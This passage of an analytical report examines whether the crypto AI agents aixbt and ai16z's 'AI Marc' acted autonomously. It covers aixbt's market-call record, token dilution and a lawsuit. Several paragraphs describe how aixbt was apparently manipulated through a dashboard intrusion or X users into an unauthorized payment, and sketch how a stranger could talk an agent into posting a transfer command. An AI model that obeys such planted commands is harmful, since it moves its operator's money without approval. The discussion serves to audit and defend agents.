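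rxbt had a reason to protect the agent's reputation, and the denial of manipulation is no more than the developer's word. But an unprotected dashboard is embarrassing as well, and new servers and keys are a sensible response to an intrusion. If a stranger had simply talked aixbt into paying, the obvious response would have been to change its prompt or disconnect Simulacrum. The evidence therefore favours an intrusion, though it doesn't exclude the possibility that the intruder entered prompts and the model wrote the replies. A complete reply log could help here, because a reply without a creation step probably didn't come from the model.

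This doesn't show that aixbt could resist manipulation. rxbt said aixbt had safeguards, but CHAOS had shown that X users could influence what aixbt did with Simulacrum. Whichever explanation is right, the payment went through without rxbt's approval.

### What the dashboard reveals about ordinary days

The theft proved that a person could post through aixbt's account. But the dashboard is weak evidence of whether the team usually did so, because anyone running a fully automated account would also want a way to test replies, remove bad ones and restart the queue.

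Readers couldn't have detected occasional inserted replies from the posts alone. Two replies among 2,000 are 0.1%, and a person can copy the agent's style. The fact that a post appeared on the account therefore doesn't prove that the model wrote it.

It is also unclear whether aixbt makes its own payments. In *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026) surveyed ten cryptocurrency investment agents and classified aixbt as an adviser, not a trader. Its wallet address is public, but they could not verify whether its transactions were autonomous or signed by a person.

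### The record of its market calls

BeInCrypto reported in January 2025 that aixbt had promoted 416 tokens. Of these, 48% rose after the mention, and the average return was 19%. The figures come from a tracker called Sentient Market. BeInCrypto gives no holding period and no benchmark, such as the return on similar tokens that aixbt had not mentioned.

It is also unclear what the average covers. If it covers all 416 tokens, and the losers fell by 20% on average, the winners must have gained about 61%. BeInCrypto's comments suggest it may cover only the winners. In that case, if the losers fell by 19% on average, the whole list lost slightly under 1%.

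A second test had a clearer sample. CryptoRank describes a trader who bought 117 tokens that aixbt had named. They returned 24.18% on average in a week when the market was weak, and the worst fell by 37.5%. That is a good result, but it comes from one trader over about a week, near the peak of the excitement over AI agents. Yu and colleagues found that the combined value of agent tokens peaked in January 2025 and fell by 88% to 99% by the middle of the year. A trader who held small AI tokens until then could easily have lost most of the money.

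Even a good return would not show that aixbt predicts prices well, because its audience can move them. Suppose it praises a token at $1.00. Followers buy, pushing the price to $1.10 within ten minutes, and an hour later it is $1.02. A tracker that compares the price before the post with the highest price afterwards records a gain of 10%, but a follower who bought at $1.08 has lost money.

Khemani cites a one-week study which found that aixbt's mentions raised prices, especially for AI tokens worth less than $100 million. Trading in most of them returned to normal within hours. PIPPIN was an exception, rising more than 600% in the days after aixbt's post of 9 January. Khemani thought the market had undervalued it and that the post drew attention to its founder's earlier work. The price chart would look the same whether aixbt had spotted a bargain or its 300,000 followers had created the rise.

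According to the Kelley School of Business at Indiana University, researchers found that tokens rose by an average of 1.83% in the first day after a human influencer's post, but were down 2.24% after 10 days and 6.53% after 30 days. aixbt may do better than human influencers, but a test that stops after a day or a week wouldn't show whether it does.

The aixbt team could separate the agent's accuracy from its audience's effect on prices by withholding a random half of its calls. Suppose that over a month similar tokens rise by 2%, the withheld picks by 5% and the published picks by 12%. The 3-point difference between similar tokens and withheld picks measures how well aixbt chooses, and the 7-point difference between withheld and published picks measures what its audience adds. Outsiders can't run this experiment because they never see the withheld calls. They can at least measure each token's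 price change over 30 days, starting half an hour after the post, and compare it with that of similar tokens.

### aixbt in late 2026

aixbt was still posting in late October 2026, though much less often. Solana Compass' *AIXBT* describes a post every three or four hours, on subjects such as a theft from an exchange, usually ending with what nobody yet knows. Solana Compass also states that no human writes these posts, but it offers no log or test in support. Six to eight posts a day would take one person very little time, so their number is no longer evidence of automation.

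The website no longer has a product called the terminal. It ranks projects by a "Trend Score", a forecast of how much extra attention each will get over the next six hours. It also grades reports of events by their sources, from "Chipped" for a single unsourced sighting to "Flawless" for one with official and wide confirmation. The project states that these grades describe the evidence, not whether a claim is true. The latest version of its data service no longer includes price data. A forecast of attention is more modest than a market prediction and easier to check, since anyone can count posts six hours later.

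People can still get access with 600,000 AIXBT, but they can now buy a subscription instead. The token peaked at $0.94 in January 2025 and now trades at a small fraction of that. The project says it gives only access, with no ownership, votes or share of revenue. The terms of 15 October 2026 name "the AIXBT team" as operator but no company or country, and rxbt remains anonymous, so a subscriber with a complaint would have trouble finding anyone to sue.

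A thief could take less from aixbt's wallet now than before. Yu and colleagues found $3,393 in it on 30 November 2025, when the token had 421,080 holders.

### Checking another agent the same way

Someone who wants to know what Finch does by itself can start by listing every route text can take to its X account. Besides the model, these may include the account's password, its API keys, a dashboard and any connected app. Ana should be able to name who has access to each. For aixbt, the important route was a dashboard that its followers could not see.

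Ana can't tell from the plugin list alone who can sign payments for Finch. Because Simulacrum treats any X profile as a wallet, Finch could have money that Ana never gave it. Suppose an admirer tips Finch $1,000 this way, and a stranger then persuades it to post a transfer command. Eliza's signing policy would not stop the payment, because Simulacrum makes the transfer. Ana could add code that blocks posts formatted as commands, or regularly move any tips to her own wallet. To test a service like this, she can have Finch post a command to send a few cents and see whether the payment needs her approval.

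The public logs should cover the posts that people act on. aixbt had a log for its replies but none for the hourly posts that moved prices. For each post, the log should record when the draft appeared, what put it in the queue, whether anyone edited it and when it went out. Someone other than the operator should keep a copy so that nobody can quietly remove an entry. The log should also list the agent's sources, although an operator may refuse to publish them. Khemani thought that part of aixbt's advantage came from data nobody else had.

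## ai16z: checking the claim of a fund run by an AI

ai16z began on 24 October 2024 as an investment fund that an Eliza agent was supposed to manage. The agent, called Marc AIndreessen or "AI Marc", imitated the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Statements from the project show that people still controlled the fund's treasury at the end of January 2025, while developers were working on the agent's trading. The best evidence of automatic trades concerns a program that sold tokens by fixed rules, and that evidence has no date.

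### The promises of October 2024

Walters launched the fund on Daos.fun, a website where a manager raises cryptocurrency from the public, issues tokens in return and invests the money for a set period. According to The Block's *Marc Andreessen shoutouts help AI-powered VC fund ai16z to nearly $100 million* (2024), token holders in a successful fund could redeem their tokens for its assets, which FINCH holders cannot do, or sell them. ai16z was due to expire after a year.

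The initial fundraising goal was about $75,000. Own Your Mind gives the amount raised as 420.69 SOL, a joke number worth about $75,000 at the time. One buyer spent 80 SOL, about $14,000, and received 17% of the tokens. ai16z (2024) reprinted his account in a recap of the first week and reported that he was donating 11% of the supply to a fund for developers and creators.

Within days, posts by the real Andreessen helped lift the token's market value to $96.6 million. The fund held about $1 million, mainly in DegenAI, the token of DegenSpartanAI, another of Walters' agents. At the peak, buyers were paying about $97 for each dollar of assets. The project also used 8% of the fund's profits to buy more DegenAI, which would support a second token from the same founder.

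ai16z's *X Space Notes* (2024), which summarise public audio discussions on X, set out how AI Marc would invest. People with enough ai16z tokens could suggest investments. The agent would track how much it would have made by following each person's tips and trust successful advisers more. Unlike the early Solana plugin's trust score, this one rated people.

Suppose a holder named Ben recommends a token with high confidence and its price halves. His score falls sharply, whereas it would have fallen only a little if he had said he was unsure. His next recommendation then counts for less, but his influence also depends on how many ai16z tokens he holds. A large holder with a poor record might therefore still outweigh a small holder with a good one. The notes don't include a formula for combining score and holdings.

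Claims about the AI's role differed on whether it already ran the fund. According to the notes of 25 October, AI Marc would trade autonomously "in the near future", with human intervention "minimized". But on Daos.fun, the fund was described as "fully managed by Marc AIndreessen". In its launch announcement, ai16z promised "a high degree of autonomy" in the early stages and described the path to full autonomy as incremental. The announcement was signed "Marc AIndreessen, Founding AI", which does not establish that a model wrote it.

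### Test trades

On 27 October, Walters and his colleague Jin described three phases: testing the technology, paper trading and live trading with real assets. By their account, the agents were still under the developers' control, running on test servers and developers' own computers. The agents would later move to a trusted execution environment, which would generate their private keys and put the agents beyond the developers' control.

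In paper trading, a program records the purchases it would have made without spending anything. Suppose a recommended token is priced at $1, and its trading pool contains $20,000 and 20,000 tokens. A paper trade of $10,000 at the quoted price records 10,000 tokens. A real purchase under the usual pool formula would get only 6,667, because the purchase drives up the price. Paper trading can therefore make tips about tokens with small trading pools look more profitable than they would be with real money.

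On 8 November, ai16z (2024) reported that AI Marc had made its first token swap "on a test wallet". The announcement gives no amount, and the wallet may have held real money or worthless test coins. The swap shows that the software could trade, but not that it could spend from the fund's treasury.

More than a month later, live trading still had not begun. Blockworks' *Stanford lab partners with team behind ‘ai16z’ AI agent project*, published on 16 December, describes the fund's assets as "set to be traded" by AI Marc. The token's market value had already passed $800 million.

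The project's website made a stronger claim around the time of the January 2025 renaming. elizaOS's page *Autonomous Investing by AI Agents* states that agents use the fund's assets, which it puts at more than $25 million, "to execute precise trade strategies". In the page's FAQ, the team says it is still working on the "autonomous investor".

The page also claims more than 45,000 partners. On the project's Discord, becoming a partner required 100,000 ai16z. At that threshold, 45,000 partners would have needed 4.5 billion tokens, about four times the total supply. The figure probably includes ordinary token holders.

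Even DegenSpartanAI, the more aggressive trader of the two agents, was unfinished. The elizaOS (2025) summary of Discord discussions for 29 January lists autonomous trading as the first priority for that agent's developers.

### Who controlled the treasury

Other projects had donated some of their own tokens to ai16z, and in late January 2025 the treasury began selling them. When holders asked why, Walters called the sales emergency measures to protect the ai16z token and pay for development, the cost of which he put at about $3 million a year. In another channel he said it was $4 million.

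The immediate problem was a $3 million position in a trading pool, which Walters thought threatened the price of ai16z. Somebody had supplied only one of the pool's two tokens, which can work like a large standing order to buy or sell. Walters said the team had selected small holdings to sell, such as those worth less than $20,000 or from unknown projects. The team did not base the selection on AI Marc's trust scores.

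The partners whose tokens were being sold objected. elizaOS (2025) reports that the community rejected a proposal to sell partner tokens and that Walters cancelled it. Holders could therefore influence him, at least by protesting. elizaOS (2025) also records Walters' argument that the tokens were donations and the DAO should be free to sell them. No clear rules covered what the DAO could do with the tokens.

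These accounts come from machine-written summaries of chat messages, and they disagree on some details, such as whether Walters sold his personal DegenAI tokens or put them in a trading pool. But the summaries consistently describe people deciding what to do with the treasury. Days earlier, according to elizaOS's *Fact Briefing* (2025) for 25 January, Walters had announced a plan to put $15 million to $30 million of the treasury's assets into pools paired with ai16z.

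In October, Protos' *Marc Andreessen’s crypto-trading AI breakthrough is human-operated* reported that people made the trades for funds on Daos.fun and that a person controlled the private key, but it cited no blockchain record. It also put the fund's peak assets at about $96 million, although that figure was the token's market value. The January sales are better evidence that people were in charge, because the treasury actually sold tokens and Walters explained the decision.

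The sales do not show how many people had a key, or whether the agent's software also had a copy. In its first week, ai16z reported a multisig (several-signature) wallet, but this was for the donated developers' fund. elizaOS's *Fact Briefing* (2025) for 30 January describes partners debating multisig as an improvement to the treasury's controls, which suggests that the treasury had either no multisig protection or too little.

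### A program that sold by fixed rules

*Marc AIndreeson*, an undated project document that survives in a copy of the documentation, contains the most specific description of real trades. Trust scores at first came only from simulated trades. The document also describes a "liquidation phase", in which the treatment of each token depended mainly on its trading volume over the past 24 hours.

If that volume was below $500,000, the program sold at most $500 at a time and waited at least five hours between sales. At that rate, selling a $100,000 holding would take about six weeks. If the volume was higher, it waited for someone to buy the token, then sold an amount equal to 20% to 40% of the purchase. The program used about 70% of the profits to buy ai16z and had bought more than 200,000 tokens so far.

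Such a program could sell all day without anyone approving each sale. But its rules require neither a language model nor holders' tips, so it is very different from an AI that picks investments. The amounts were probably small too. At ai16z's highest price, 200,000 tokens would have cost about $500,000, or 2% of the $25 million advertised on the website.

The document does not name a wallet, so it is unclear whether the program sold from the main treasury. To help settle this, an analyst with the treasury's address could search Solana's public ledger for sales of $500 or less at least five hours apart, or for sales that followed other people's purchases in the stated proportion. A long run of such sales would indicate that a program was trading and when it made its first trade, but could not show that a model had chosen any of the tokens.

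| Date | What the project reported | Did the agent control the main treasury? |
|---|---|---|
| 27 October 2024 | Agents on test servers, with live trading as the last of three phases | No, this was a plan |
| 8 November 2024 | One swap from a test wallet | Not shown |
| Late January 2025 | Sales of donated tokens, explained by Walters | No, people chose these sales |
| Undated | Sales by fixed rules and purchases of over 200,000 ai16z | Not shown, since the wallet is not named |

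This evidence does not show whether or when AI Marc started investing the main treasury without human involvement. It may have done so after January 2025, but the project would need to identify the wallet, the program that signed its transactions and the trades before anyone could confirm it.

### From ai16z to elizaOS

The token still rose. CoinMarketCap's *ai16z price* page gives a peak of $2.48 on 2 January 2025, when the market value was near $2.5 billion, about 100 times the $25 million in the fund. The price then fell quickly, and the renaming later that month, after Andreessen Horowitz objected, did not reverse the decline. By August 2025 the token's market value was about $100 million, according to The Defiant.

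In September 2025 Eliza Labs announced that holders would exchange ai16z for a new token, elizaOS. The Block's *Eliza Labs migrating from 'experimental' ai16z token to elizaOS* (2025) reported a rate of six new tokens for each old one. The exchange started on 6 November, 13 days after the fund's original expiry date.

Some reports say that the supply grew from 1.1 billion tokens to 11 billion, and others that it grew from 6.6 billion to 11 billion. elizaOS's *Tokenomics* (2025) explains that about 1.1 billion ai16z tokens were converted into 6.6 billion elizaOS tokens, at six new tokens for each old one. The project then allowed the total to rise to 11 billion by adding 4.4 billion tokens for other purposes. The real expansion was therefore from 6.6 billion to 11 billion, since the 1.1 billion figure counts the old tokens before conversion.

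elizaOS describes the increase from 6.6 billion to 11 billion as 40%. It is actually 67%. The 4.4 billion additional tokens make up 40% of the final supply, which is probably where the figure came from.

Suppose Ben owned 1% of all ai16z, or 11 million tokens. A ten-for-one exchange would have given him 110 million elizaOS, still 1% of the supply. The actual rate was six for one, so he got 66 million, or 0.6% of the full 11 billion. Bankless' *Eliza's Ethereum Migration* describes the other four of every ten new tokens as going to the project's treasury.

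The dilution happened in stages. At the start, the circulating supply rose by 882 million tokens to 7.48 billion, so Ben's share of it was 0.88%. By May 2026 the supply was 8.86 billion, according to CoinMarketCap's *elizaOS price* page, and his share was 0.74%.

Own Your Mind lists the new allocations as 15% of the supply for private investors, 10% for the team, 4.5% for the foundation and 2.5% for the wider community of projects. That leaves 8%, which matches the 882 million tokens that elizaOS set aside for exchange listings and trading pools. The team's tokens were to stay locked until 21 October 2026, and the private investors' tokens for at least a year. If the contracts worked as described, neither group could have sold these particular tokens before Walters declared the token dead in August.

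The project's website had assured holders that only a DAO vote could create more ai16z. The exchange bypassed that protection because the extra units belonged to a new token with its own contract. According to Own Your Mind, the team arranged the private investors' 15% without involving the DAO.

### Pikabea v. Walters

In April 2026 Gorka Pikabea, a token buyer living in Spain, sued Walters, Eliza Labs, the DAO and Sebastian Quinn-Watson, another person connected with the project. He filed the case in the federal court for the Southern District of New York on behalf of everyone who had bought the tokens since the launch. ClaimDepot's *They Named It After a Top VC Firm* dates the filing to 20 April and lists six claims, including false advertising, negligent misrepresentation and unjust enrichment.

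Blockport's *Lawsuit Accuses AI16Z, ELIZAOS Creators of Token Fraud* reports that the complaint alleged the supposedly autonomous investment system was operated manually, and that Walters and other insiders controlled it. ClaimDepot cites the October 2024 Protos article for the manual operation, so the article and the lawsuit should not count as two independent findings, at least on this point.

Other allegations concerned insiders' profits. The complaint said that Walters publicly denied in November 2024 that the project would create a new coin, even though he was working on one. When he released it on 19 November, an older token with nearly the same name lost about 87% of its value. The complaint also listed three wallet sales near the top of the market, totaling about $9.8 million, and said that one trader had made $39 million. Neither ClaimDepot nor Blockport identifies that trader as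 an insider.

The complaint also accused the defendants of diluting holders by 40% without public notice. The 40% figure is correct for the full supply of 11 billion tokens. The claim that there was no public notice is harder to accept in full, because The Block had reported the six-for-one rate about six weeks before the exchange began. But people who bought before September 2025 could not have known the rate, and later buyers could not tell from it who would get the other tokens.

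Walters called the claim "ridiculous" but said the project did not have the money to fight it. According to The Block's *Eliza Labs founder declares native token 'dead,' winds down foundation* (2026), the team settled with a group of holders by giving them the remaining treasury and its other available funds. Pikabea's claims were dismissed with prejudice on 8 July, so he cannot bring them again. The wider class's claims were dismissed without prejudice, so other buyers could still sue, but the money that might have paid them has gone to the holders who settled.

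No court ruled on whether the fund was autonomous. A settlement is not an admission, and a defendant without money may settle even if the plaintiffs' case is weak. The settlement also ended the plaintiffs' chance to obtain through the court server logs and signing records that could have shown who or what made the trades.

The evidence from 2024 and early 2025 supports part of the complaint, since people controlled the treasury while the website was already advertising AI agents that traded with it. It does not support a broader claim that the technology was a sham. Eliza was working software that other people used, and Patlan and colleagues had watched an Eliza agent make real payments. Whether buyers were misled depends partly on what they read. Buyers who followed the October discussions could have learned that live trading had not yet started, but those who saw only "fully managed by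 Marc AIndreessen" would have had no reason to suspect it.

### What remains after the foundation

When Walters announced the foundation's closure in August 2026, he ruled out buybacks, supply reductions and any other support for the token, though he is continuing his open-source work. The token's contracts remain on Solana, Ethereum, Base and BNB Chain, so people can still trade it.

The old ai16z token still exists because some holders never exchanged it. This explains why reports of the market value in August differ so widely. The Defiant's *Eliza Labs' Shaw Walters Says ai16z Token Is 'Dead'* gives about $305,000 for the token that was once worth $2.5 billion, which is ai16z. The other reported value, $2.1 million, is probably for elizaOS.

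Prices per token support this reading:

| Token | Earlier price in 2026 | Market value reported in August | Implied price in August |
|---|---|---|---|
| ai16z, about 1.09 billion units | $0.00098 | $305,000 | $0.00028 |
| elizaOS, about 8.86 billion units in May | $0.00099 | $2.1 million | $0.00024 |

Both tokens would then have lost roughly three-quarters of their value since the earlier date. If the $305,000 referred to elizaOS instead, its price would have fallen by about 97% since May.

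Someone who bought 1,000 ai16z at the peak paid $2,480. If they exchanged the tokens for 6,000 elizaOS, their holding was worth about $1.42 at the implied August price, compared with about 28 cents if they kept the old tokens.
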